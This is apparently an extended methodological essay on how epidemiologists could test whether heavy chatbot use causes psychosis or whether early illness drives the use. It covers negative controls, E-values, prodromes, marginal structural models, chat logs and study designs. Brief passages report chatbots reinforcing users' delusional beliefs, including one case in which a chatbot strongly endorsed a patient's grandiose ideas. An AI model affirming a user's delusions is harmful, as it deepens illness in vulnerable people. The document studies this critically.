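A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect unless something is wrong with the study. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions. First, a negative-control outcome must be one that the exposure cannot cause, and a negative-control exposure must be one that cannot cause the outcome. Second, the control must be subject to the same bias as the comparison of interest.

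Suppose a study adjusts for psychiatric diagnoses and finds that people who used chatbots heavily in 2026 had twice as many first psychotic episodes as other people. The researchers could check who in each group took sleeping pills in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so it can't have affected those prescriptions. If the heavy users were 1.5 times as likely to have taken sleeping pills, even after the same adjustment, the two groups probably already differed in ways the diagnoses did not capture.

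Dividing 2 by 1.5 to get a corrected relative risk of 1.3 would be justified only if the hidden differences affected sleeping-pill prescriptions and psychosis equally, which is hard to know. An equal number of prescriptions would not rule out confounding either, because a bereavement in 2026 might lead someone to use a chatbot heavily and also raise their risk of psychosis, yet be unrelated to their sleep in 2021.

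Heavy use of chatbots for routine tasks could serve as a negative-control exposure, if we assume it cannot cause psychosis. In Buck and Maheux's survey, symptom scores correlated at 0.15 with using AI for such tasks and at 0.33 with using it for emotional support. People with more symptoms therefore seem to use AI somewhat more for both purposes. If heavy task use were also associated with later psychosis, selection would be a likely reason. But loneliness may lead people to confide in a chatbot without affecting how often they use it for spreadsheets, so even if task use showed no association with psychosis, the comparison for emotional use could still be confounded.

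A negative control can also give a null result because the sample is small or because two biases cancel out. It can give a positive result for reasons other than confounding, such as measurement error. Bas Penning de Vries and Rolf Groenwold warn in *Negative controls* that the method may therefore miss the bias it is meant to detect, or pick up a different one. Researchers often neglect this problem. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, and only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

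### The E-value

Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. For a relative risk (RR) above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A relative risk of 2 gives 2 + √2, or 3.41. An unmeasured confounder could fully explain this result if it multiplied the risk of psychosis by 3.41 and was also 3.41 times as common among heavy users as among lighter users. If one of these associations were weaker than 3.41, the other would have to be stronger. VanderWeele and Ding give a formula for the most that a confounder could inflate a relative risk:

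maximum inflation = (A × B) / (A + B − 1)

Here A is the factor by which the confounder multiplies the risk of psychosis, and B is how many times as common it is among heavy users. If a vulnerability increased risk tenfold, it would need to be only 2.25 times as common among heavy users to explain a relative risk of 2. With the rates of use in Buck and Maheux's survey, it would be 1.84 times as common, which could inflate the relative risk by a factor of at most 1.70. Correcting for this would leave a relative risk of 2 at no less than about 1.2.

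This is an upper limit, and a rare confounder may have much less effect. If 3% of heavy users and 1% of lighter users have a vulnerability that multiplies their risk by 50, the formula gives a maximum inflation factor of 2.9, but the actual factor is 1.7 because so few people have the vulnerability.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to 1. If the interval around a relative risk of 2 ran from 1.2 to 3.3, the E-value for the lower end would be only 1.69. A confounder of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

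*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises using an odds ratio in the E-value formula only when fewer than 15% of people have the outcome. First-episode psychosis is well below that threshold, but elevated scores on a screening questionnaire are too common. In Buck and Maheux's survey, the odds ratio for elevated scores was 2.56, which would give an E-value of 4.6. But elevated scores were only 1.83 times as common among people who used AI several times a day, which gives an E-value of 3.1. Neither number would help if the symptoms had caused the heavy use, because the E-value concerns only confounding.

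No particular E-value is high enough to establish causation. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers using E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that those few had E-values similar to the rest. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend comparing the E-value with the known strength of likely confounders. They also warn that a study missing data on three or four important confounders probably cannot provide a reasonable estimate. This warning would apply to a study of chatbots and psychosis that lacked information on earlier symptoms, loneliness, sleep and drug use.

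## Testing whether early illness led to chatbot use

Adjusting for psychiatric history accounts only for illness recorded before the heavy chatbot use began, so it misses illness that is just starting when the use increases. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and Sarma told UCSF Magazine that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis in the same way.

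### How a prodrome could raise chatbot use

People who withdraw from their friends have more time and fewer people to talk to. If they also can't sleep, they may want company when only a chatbot will answer. People who have begun to notice strange coincidences want an explanation, and they may be too embarrassed or suspicious to ask their family. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study of 20 people's Google searches before their first admission for psychosis. Fifteen had looked for information about mental health, and 15 had included delusional ideas in their searches.

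Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She began discussing her marriage with a chatbot about a year before doctors treated her for a first psychotic episode. Her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, while she slept less and talked less to her husband. She eventually became convinced that he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. Although her chatbot use began before her psychosis, her prodrome may have started earlier still, since withdrawal and poor sleep are typical prodromal symptoms and many prodromes last longer than a year. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that emerging illness may have led her to the chatbot, and that the influence may have run both ways.

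### How long the early illness lasts

Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, searched the health records of 1,545 people in South London who had a first psychotic episode. They excluded the six months before diagnosis, because diagnoses often come late and symptoms from those months might belong to the episode itself. Even so, about 85% had an earlier psychotic symptom on record. The median time from the first such symptom to the six-month cut-off was 12 to 13 months, so psychotic symptoms typically began about a year and a half before diagnosis. If other symptoms such as low mood are included, the figure is 21 months. *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, which used a larger set of records, reports a median prodrome of 24 months for psychotic disorders.

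These patients may not be typical. Only 32% of the first-episode patients in the South London services had records that went back far enough, and people who seek help early may have longer or more obvious prodromes. Inns and colleagues cite an estimate that 78% of patients have a prodrome, but the studies behind it range from 22% to 100%.

Once psychosis begins, the median delay before treatment is 14 weeks worldwide. The mean is higher, at nearly 43 weeks, because some patients wait for years. A researcher who asks newly admitted patients how much they used a chatbot in the past month will therefore often be asking about a time when the patients were already psychotic.

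### What people did online before a first admission

The closest evidence on how chatbot use might change comes from search engines and Facebook. *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020) examined the Google histories of 36 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 38 with mood disorders and 31 healthy volunteers. The number of searches didn't change significantly in the year before patients' first psychiatric admission, although the researchers had expected search activity to change as symptoms got worse. The healthy volunteers searched more than twice as often as the patients.

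Over the whole year, people with schizophrenia or a related disorder searched more between midnight and six in the morning than the volunteers did. But they searched less at those hours in the last six months before admission than in the six months before that. We would expect an increase if they were staying up later and later to search.

The gap between patients and volunteers may be partly an artefact. The volunteers averaged nearly three more years of education than the patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The researchers also excluded anyone with 30 or more weeks without a search, which removed 16 of the 47 volunteers but only eight of these 44 patients. Removing so many inactive volunteers would have raised the average search activity of those who remained.

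*Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in the four weeks before a first admission, when patients averaged 193 searches and volunteers 333. The researchers recruited from largely the same clinics over the same period, so this does not independently confirm the earlier finding. Their results on relapse are contradictory. The table shows more searches in the four weeks before a relapse than in the four weeks after discharge (168 against 97), but the text describes a reduction in search frequency before relapse.

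Facebook messages may be a better guide, since using a chatbot is more like messaging a friend than like searching. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) covers messages from 79 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The average number of messages per person rose from 552 in the earliest three months of an 18-month period to 865 in the three months before admission, while healthy volunteers' average fell from 672 to 489. But the patients' counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,117 in the last three months, so chance could easily explain the rise, and the paper reports no statistical test of it.

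These studies don't establish that people use chatbots more during a prodrome, and some people may use them less. Reverse causation can therefore hide a real harm as well as create the appearance of one. For example, if heavy use fell from 10% to 5% during the prodrome, a chatbot that doubled the odds of psychosis would look roughly harmless.

### The same error in drug research

Horwitz and Feinstein (1980), in *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies*, describe how a drug appears to cause a disease when doctors prescribe it for an early symptom, before anyone has diagnosed the disease. In a study of oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining, about 10% of the patients who had taken oestrogen said their doctor had prescribed it for uterine bleeding, which may already have been a symptom of the cancer.

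Painkillers are another example. According to *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, men who take them are more likely to have advanced prostate cancer, especially if they started recently, because the cancer spreads to the bones and causes pain before doctors find it. The closest parallel to chatbots may be benzodiazepines, sedatives that some studies have linked to dementia. *Exposome influences* attributes the inconsistent results at least partly to protopathic bias, because doctors often prescribe these drugs for insomnia and agitation, which can be early signs of dementia.

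Protopathic bias can be present even when the drug is harmful. In *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer* (1985), 31% of 425 women with cancer of the womb lining had used oestrogen, compared with 15% of 792 women without it, an odds ratio of about 2.5. If a tenth of the women with cancer who had used oestrogen took it only because of bleeding, counting them as unexposed would lower the ratio to about 2.2. The risk remained raised in women who had stopped taking oestrogen, which a recent prescription for early bleeding could not explain.

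In other cases the bias can be large enough to create the whole association. Øland, Ranch and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse causation bias*, simulated patients using tacrolimus, an eczema ointment. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema, and patients with misdiagnosed lymphoma are more likely to move on to tacrolimus when their first treatment fails. The simulated ointment had no effect on cancer, yet its users developed lymphoma at about three times the rate of people on the first treatment. The researchers work for the company that sells the ointment and have an interest in this explanation, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The result also depends heavily on how often each group switches treatment. When 25% of the misdiagnosed lymphoma patients switched to tacrolimus, the ratio was 3.1 if 5% of true eczema patients switched too, but only 1.1 if 20% did.

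### Measuring use before the prodrome

The same calculation works for chatbots. Suppose that chatbots are harmless and that 10% of people use them heavily. Among people who will later have a diagnosis of psychosis, heavy use is also 10% until the prodrome begins, and then rises to 30%. A study that compares recent use in patients and healthy people would find:

odds ratio = (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 3.9

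A study of use before the prodrome would find that 10% of both groups used chatbots, an odds ratio of 1. Drug researchers call the gap between the exposure they count and the outcome a lag. The right lag is hard to choose because prodromes vary in length. The table assumes that everyone has a prodrome and that half of prodromes last longer than 24 months.

| When researchers measure use | Patients already in a prodrome | Patients using chatbots heavily | Odds ratio |
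|---|---|---|---|
| Just before diagnosis | 100% | 30% | 3.9 |
| 12 months before | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 24 months before | 50% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Before any prodrome | 0% | 10% | 1.0 |

Even with a two-year lag, a harmless product would still have an odds ratio of 2.3. Researchers can repeat the analysis with several lags, as *Association of lithium versus valproate initiation with all-cause mortality and incident dementia* does at 6, 12 and 24 months. An odds ratio that keeps falling as the lag grows suggests reverse causation.

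We would also see this pattern if chatbots caused psychosis quickly. Suppose that the prodrome has no effect on use, and that heavy use doubles the risk of psychosis, but only during the month of use. Suppose also that, because habits change, only 30% of people who used a chatbot heavily three years ago are heavy users now, compared with about 8% of everyone else. A study of current use would correctly find a relative risk of 2. A study of use three years ago would find 1.3 / 1.08, or about 1.2, and with a few hundred cases it could easily miss the effect.

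The length of the lag matters because many of the reported cases unfolded within weeks or months. The Danish man who uploaded his diary developed his ideas about a resistance movement over four weeks. A long lag would classify him as someone who had not used a chatbot heavily, and so exclude the kind of harm that worries clinicians.

A lag also means studying old products. For someone who fell ill in December 2026, a study with a three-year lag would measure their use in December 2023, before GPT-4o existed. If that study found no effect, we would learn little about GPT-4o or the models that replaced it.

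Plotting when each patient's heavy chatbot use began shows more than a single lag can. *Proton Pump Inhibitor Use and Clinical Outcomes in Atrial Fibrillation During Anticoagulation* plots when patients first took a stomach-acid drug before events such as bleeding, and treats any clustering shortly before those events as a sign of possible timing bias rather than an effect of the drug. For chatbots, such clustering could mean either that heavy use contributed to the illness or that early illness led to heavy use. Case-crossover studies, which compare a person's use just before an episode with that person's earlier use, have the same problem. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms, not just whether it began before the diagnosis.

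### Vanderbilt's first episodes

The Vanderbilt study lacks those dates, so its high share of first episodes (17 of 28 cases, against three of 17 neutral users) is hard to interpret. The odds ratio is 7.2, but with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 31.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* offers the plausible explanation that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots. A person with a new suspicion may still be open to persuasion either way, and is less likely to be taking antipsychotic medication. But the chatbots probably didn't start most of these illnesses, since at most three of the 17 first episodes were catalyst cases.

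Reverse causation would produce the same pattern. People whose thoughts have just become strange have a reason to ask a chatbot about them repeatedly, and perhaps more need to ask than people who have had schizophrenia for ten years and already have a diagnosis and a psychiatrist.

More thorough history-taking in first episodes could also explain why they are more common among the cases than among neutral users. For this to be the whole explanation, staff would have to be about seven times as likely to record harmful use in a first episode as in a later one. That is possible because they record so little of it. They might, for example, record 7% of cases in first episodes and 1% in later ones.

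The neutral users are a poor comparison. Patients are more likely to mention looking up recipes with ChatGPT to a therapist they have seen for years than to a doctor in an emergency department, so we should expect few first episodes among the neutral users. Patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are a better comparison, because their symptoms were the reason staff wrote about AI. Eight of those 28 were in a first episode, and using them as the comparison group reduces the odds ratio from 7.2 to 3.9.

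### When symptoms and use reinforce each other

Causation and reverse causation can both occur in the same person. Daniel's suspicions led him to the chatbot, its replies strengthened them, and the stronger suspicions led him back to it. Ordinary adjustment fails here because his suspicions in February are both a result of his use in January and a cause of his use in March. If researchers adjust for the February suspicions, they miss some of the harm done by his January use, but if they don't, they may attribute the effects of those suspicions to his March use.

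Suppose that researchers follow 100,000 people at raised risk of psychosis, half of whom use a chatbot heavily in January. The heavy and light users are otherwise alike. In February, 40% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users have suspicions, so heavy use has doubled the number. In March, 75% of people with suspicions use the chatbot heavily, compared with 25% of people without them. The risk of psychosis over the following year depends on February's suspicions and March's use:

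| | Light use in March | Heavy use in March |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicions in February | 0.5% | 1% |
| Suspicions in February | 2% | 4% |

If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both months, 40% would have suspicions and the overall risk would be 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%. If everyone used it lightly in both months, 20% would have suspicions and the risk would be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%. The true relative risk of heavy versus light use throughout is therefore 2.2 / 0.8 = 2.75.

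If researchers compared people who used the chatbot heavily in both months with people who used it lightly in both, without adjustment, they would find risks of 3.0% and 0.6%, a relative risk of 4.9. Adjusting for suspicions in February would lower the relative risk to 2.0, but both estimates would be wrong.

A marginal structural model gets the right answer by weighting people. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone with their symptoms would use the chatbot as they did in March. A heavy user with suspicions gets a weight of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, because heavy use is common among people with suspicions. A heavy user without suspicions gets 1 / 0.25 = 4, because that person also stands in for three similar people who used it lightly.

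| Heavy users in both months | People | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With suspicions in February | 15,000 | 1.33 | 20,000 | 800 |
| Without suspicions in February | 7,500 | 4 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Total | 22,500 | | 50,000 | 1,100 |

The weighted risk is 1,100 / 50,000 = 2.2%, as it should be. The same procedure gives 0.8% for light users. In the weighted group, February's suspicions no longer predict March's use, so they no longer distort the comparison. The suspicions still count as harm from January's use.

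Marginal structural models have changed conclusions before. *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine on the survival of HIV-positive men* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) examined a drug that doctors gave mainly to patients whose immune systems were failing. Patients on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start of the study lowered this ratio to 2.3, but a marginal structural model gave 0.7, which suggests that the drug was protecting them.

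For chatbots, the method would require repeated measurements of symptoms and use, perhaps every week or two, because a yearly questionnaire would miss the whole sequence in Daniel's case. It also assumes that researchers have measured everything that affects both use and illness. If insomnia affects both and nobody recorded it, the weights will be wrong. The estimate also becomes unstable when some combinations of symptoms and use are very rare. If only 1% of people with suspicions used the chatbot lightly, each of those light users would get a weight of 100, and a single case among them could change the result.

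### What dated chat logs can settle

Chat logs record when someone used a chatbot and what both sides wrote, so they don't depend on memory. Suppose Daniel's logs show that he used the chatbot for half an hour a day until 14 January, when he first mentioned his suspicion of his lecturers, and for more than three hours a day from 2 February. The heavy use can't have caused the suspicion, because it started later. If he had instead been using the chatbot for five hours a day since October and mentioned nothing odd until January, it would be harder to believe that early illness led to his heavy use.

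Logs can also show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether the user became more certain after the chatbot agreed. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs. But logs don't show when the illness began, because a person may be suspicious for months before typing anything about it.

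A transcript can't replace a psychiatric examination. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want clinicians to report suspected cases, ask patients to donate transcripts, and link these to health records of admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

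Researchers at UCSF and Stanford University are attempting something similar. They plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In autumn 2026 they were inviting patients from UCSF's psychiatric clinics to take part, and Sarma described the study's aims but no results.

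The study could show whether use typically rises before or after the first recorded symptoms. Changes in language might help date those symptoms. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, 51 patients used more words about anger and death in their Facebook posts before a relapse than when they were relatively well. But patients' logs alone can't show how often the same sequence of heavy use and odd ideas occurs in people who stay well. That would require logs collected in the same way from people who never became ill. Patients who donate their logs may also differ from those who delete them or are too suspicious to share them.

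Researchers could use logs to answer similar questions about suicide. Moon, Van Meter and colleagues (2021), in *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders*, examined the searches that 43 young people made in the three months before a hospital admission for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Chat logs from the same period would also include the chatbot's replies. If someone wrote about a plan to die in their first conversation, the chatbot did not give them the idea, though its later replies could still have made an attempt more likely.

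### What happened with cannabis

Researchers have spent decades on the same question about cannabis and psychosis. In *Self reported cannabis use as a risk factor for schizophrenia in Swedish conscripts of 1969*, Stanley Zammit and colleagues (2002) tested for reverse causation by excluding men who developed schizophrenia within five years of conscription. The association with cannabis remained much the same. Few prodromes last that long, so early illness is unlikely to explain the association.

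Other cohort studies tested both directions. In the German study by Henquet and colleagues, young people with a predisposition to psychosis were not significantly more likely to use cannabis four years later. The odds ratio was 1.4 (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.3), so the study couldn't rule out a doubling of the odds. *Cannabis use predicts future psychotic symptoms, and vice versa* (Ferdinand and colleagues, 2005), a 14-year Dutch study, found effects in both directions. Cannabis users who had never had psychotic symptoms were 2.8 times as likely as non-users to develop them, and people with psychotic symptoms who had never used cannabis were 1.7 times as likely as others to start.

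Sibling comparisons control for much of what families share, including upbringing and about half of the genetic differences between people. They don't rule out reverse causation, because the sibling who is becoming ill may be the one who starts to smoke. Giuseppe Giordano and colleagues (2015) therefore combined sibling comparisons with a lag in *The association between cannabis abuse and subsequent schizophrenia*. In the Swedish population, people with a record of cannabis abuse had about ten times the odds of schizophrenia. When the researchers compared full siblings and required seven years between the record and the diagnosis, the risk was just under twofold.

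Another approach, Mendelian randomisation, uses genetic variants because a later illness can't change them. If variants that make people more likely to use cannabis are also associated with schizophrenia, cannabis may be a cause. If variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia are associated with cannabis use, that risk may lead people to use cannabis. Suzanne Gage and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing causality in associations between cannabis use and schizophrenia risk*, found some evidence that starting cannabis raises the risk of schizophrenia and stronger evidence for the reverse. A larger analysis by Joëlle Pasman and colleagues (2018) found clear evidence only that a liability to schizophrenia increases cannabis use.

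The genetic results don't refute the cohort results, because the variants only weakly predict whether someone has ever tried cannabis and so may miss harm from heavy use. Some variants may also affect psychosis independently of cannabis. Together, the studies make it likely that people prone to psychosis use more cannabis and that heavy use adds to their risk, though by much less than the tenfold association in the Swedish population would suggest.

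Researchers could test whether a liability to psychosis increases chatbot use without waiting for anyone to fall ill. They can already use large genetic databases to calculate a person's inherited risk of schizophrenia. If volunteers with a higher risk used chatbots more heavily, that would be evidence of such an effect. Testing whether chatbot use increases the risk of psychosis is harder, because researchers would first have to find genetic variants that influence chatbot use.

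## Choosing an observational study design

Observational studies compare people who use chatbots differently, or the same people at different times, without researchers deciding who uses a chatbot. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a cohort or case-control study comparing psychosis or suicide in chatbot users and non-users, so anyone planning one has to learn from research on other exposures.

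Research on stimulant drugs suggests that relying on a single study design is risky. *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults* (Bach, Franck and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of whether stimulants prescribed for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder cause psychosis. One study compared 1,374 people who had psychosis with 2,748 who did not. People with a recent amphetamine prescription had 2.7 times the odds of psychosis, but a methylphenidate prescription made no clear difference. Another study compared different periods in the same young people's lives and found 1.86 times the odds of a hospital admission for psychosis or mania in the 60 days after they started a stimulant. A Swedish study compared the 12 weeks before and after people started methylphenidate and found almost no change. These studies covered different drugs and patients,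 so design is only one possible reason they disagree.

### A cohort study written as a target trial

A cohort study follows people with different exposures and counts how many in each group fall ill. In 2016, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed planning such studies as imitations of a randomised trial, which they called the target trial. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* describes three steps. Researchers state the causal question, write the protocol of the trial they would run if they could, and explain how the available data will stand in for each part of it. For chatbots and psychosis, the protocol might look like this:

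| Part of the protocol | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 18 to 30, with five years of health records, no psychotic disorder, no antipsychotic prescription, and at most ten minutes a day of emotional conversation with a chatbot over the past three months |
| Start of follow-up | The week in which a person first averages an hour a day, and the same calendar week for the people compared with them |
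| Exposure | Starting to have emotional conversations with a chatbot for an hour a day or more |
| Comparison | Staying at ten minutes a day or less |
| Substitute for random assignment | Adjustment for psychiatric history, symptoms, sleep, loneliness and drug use, all measured before the start |
| Outcome | A first psychotic episode within three years, which psychiatrists diagnose without knowing how the person used chatbots |

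Starting follow-up at the wrong time can make heavy use look safer than it is. Suppose researchers define heavy users as people who used a harmless chatbot for an hour a day throughout the first half of 2026, and they count episodes from 1 January. Someone who has a breakdown in March and stops using the chatbot then counts as a light user. By definition, heavy users can have no episodes before July, so their risk for the year looks about half as high as it really is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The protocol in the table avoids it by placing anyone who starts heavy use in January in the exposed group from that week, even if they have a breakdown and stop in March.

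Errors of this kind are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias that the researchers introduced through the design.

A cohort study of psychosis has to be very large because first episodes are rare. If 13.4% of young adults use a chatbot heavily, and the rate of first episodes among the rest is 44.2 per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow roughly 240,000 people for three years to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. Only about 340 of those people would develop psychosis. A study that large would need national or regional health records, but these don't include chatbot use, and the companies that hold usage data don't know which users develop psychosis. *Invited commentary* describes a similar trade-off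 in medical research generally, where large databases include enough people but often lack data on important confounders, while purpose-built cohorts measure more confounders but may be too small or too vague about timing.

A complete cohort removes selective reporting, because it counts everyone who falls ill, whether or not a journalist hears about them. The comparison group shows how many episodes would occur by coincidence. Measuring use before diagnosis helps with reverse causation only if researchers also delay the exposure window to allow for long prodromes. Confounding is harder to remove. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* expresses cautious optimism about how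 well emulation reproduces trial results, particularly when the observational study closely matches the trial.

A close match would be difficult for chatbots. Two people who spend an hour a day with the same chatbot can have very different conversations, whereas two people who take the same pill receive the same substance. It may also become hard to find people who use chatbots for less than ten minutes a day. Researchers could avoid needing a group of such light users by estimating the effect of five additional hours of chatbot use a week. *How work hours affect well-being* takes a similar approach, using data on 24,579 adults in New Zealand to estimate how average well-being would change if people worked ten hours a week more, or ten hours less, than they actually did.

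Researchers can detect some of the biases in a cohort study. Negative controls, such as sick leave taken before heavy use began, may show that the groups still differ after adjustment. A cluster of episodes within weeks of starting heavy use would raise the possibility of reverse causation. Unequal loss to follow-up is another warning sign.

### What existing cohorts of AI users have found

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parikh, McCormick and colleagues outline a cohort study of chatbot use and depression among people aged 13 to 17. Researchers would measure use over 12 months with questionnaires and phone logs, and count new episodes of depression among participants never diagnosed with it before. As of April 2026, they knew of no long-term cohort that linked AI use to health outcomes.

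In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) emulated a target trial using three waves of an American survey between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 adults, 15.0% used generative AI several times a week or more. These frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others on a 27-point depression questionnaire at follow-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. They conclude that AI is unlikely to make most American adults more depressed.

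That is reasonable evidence against a large average effect on depression, but it has little bearing on psychosis. Only 3,109 participants (16.3%) returned for follow-up. At the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, we would expect fewer than one first psychotic episode among them in six months. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If the depression score of one frequent user in 1,000 rose by 20 points, the group's average would rise by only 0.02. In HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers say they cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals".

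The low return rate can also bias the results. If frequent users who became depressed were half as likely to return as everyone else who became depressed, the results would not show a doubling of the risk. Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out, but they can judge that resemblance only from information collected before the dropouts left.

An earlier survey with the same lead author, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that among 20,847 people, those who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured use and depression at the same time, so depressed people may have used AI more. Perlis and his co-authors suggest that confounding may explain the earlier result. Another possibility is that daily use is harmful and that their emulated trial diluted the effect by also counting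 people who used AI only several times a week.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being at follow-up, after allowing for their initial well-being and later use. However, people who were still using it intensively at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that sustained use displaces human contact. But the follow-up survey measured use, well-being and human contact at the same time, so people whose well-being had declined may instead have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to Character.AI, as someone in a prodrome might.

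Studies described as cohort studies do not always compare users with non-users. The Vanderbilt researchers describe *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* as a cohort study, but they did not compare the incidence of psychosis between patients who used chatbots and those who did not.

### Case-control studies in first-episode clinics

A case-control study begins with people who are already ill and compares their past exposure with that of people who are not. This is much more efficient than a cohort study when the illness is rare, because researchers don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of people who stay well.

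Clinics for first-episode psychosis would be a natural place to recruit cases. In Buck and Maheux's survey, about 13.4% of the young adults who had used generative AI did so several times a day. If the same share of controls were heavy users, a study with about 710 cases and as many controls would have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 would take about 220 of each, and an odds ratio of 1.2 would take about 3,800 of each. At 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 adults a year, a population of about 2.7 million adults would have 710 cases a year. Several clinics working together could recruit that many in a year or two.

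Recall is a serious weakness because patients and their families look for an explanation of what happened, and many will have read about AI-associated psychosis. Suppose that chatbots are harmless and 13.4% of both groups were heavy users. If one in 15 of the patients who were not heavy users remembers having been one, and no controls make this mistake, the odds ratio will be about 1.5, which is the effect that the study was large enough to detect. Recall could also err in the other direction, since patients who still trust the chatbot may play down how much they used it.

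Poorly chosen controls can bias the result just as much. Controls should come from the same population as the cases, meaning people who would have gone to the same clinics if they had become psychotic. A random sample of people of the same age registered with local doctors would come close. Volunteers from a paid survey website would be cheaper, but they might use AI unusually often. If heavy use truly had an odds ratio of 1.5, about 18.8% of patients would be heavy users. If 25% of the volunteers were heavy users, the study would report an odds ratio of 0.7, making a harmful product appear protective.

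Patients with depression or anxiety are another possible control group. They would probably search their memories as hard as patients with psychosis do, which reduces recall bias. But distress may also have led them to use chatbots heavily, which would hide some of the harm. Using two control groups is a useful check. If the odds ratio is 2 with local residents as controls but 1 with depressed or anxious patients, researchers have to explain the difference before they can trust either result.

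Usage logs would reduce the reliance on memory. Researchers could ask patients and controls to export their chat histories, then measure hours of use on particular dates. However, some people may refuse, and the histories may be incomplete. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a patient who supplied a transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot's replies were highly supportive of his grandiose ideas, and nothing in the transcript showed that he had asked for this. Shah and Morrin point out that he might have done so in a separate chat that they never saw. To check whether refusals bias the results, researchers could compare the self-reported use of people who share their logs with that of people who refuse, separately for patients and controls. A large difference among patients but not controls,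 or the reverse, would suggest that the logs are misleading.

Recruiting every new patient, whatever the subject of their delusions, removes most selective reporting. The controls show how common heavy use is among people who stayed well, so researchers can also test whether coincidence explains the cases. But a case-control study does not remove confounding by itself, and is especially open to reverse causation unless researchers measure use from before the first symptoms.

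Deaths by suicide present another difficulty, because researchers cannot interview the people who died. Relatives may not know that the person confided in a chatbot, whereas living controls can describe their own use. Researchers could interview the controls' relatives instead, so that the information is equally incomplete for both groups. Access to the dead person's chatbot account would be better, if the family and the law allowed it.

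### Comparing siblings

Comparing a sibling who used chatbots heavily with one who did not removes a good deal of confounding by genes and upbringing, which no questionnaire could fully measure. The cannabis research showed that an association can shrink greatly when researchers compare siblings. The design needs records of family relationships, diagnoses and chatbot use.

Only families in which one sibling became ill and the siblings' use differed affect the estimate. Suppose researchers find 1,000 pairs with one ill sibling, and use differs in 200 of them. If the ill sibling was the heavy user in 120 of those pairs and the well sibling in the other 80, the odds ratio is 120 / 80 = 1.5.

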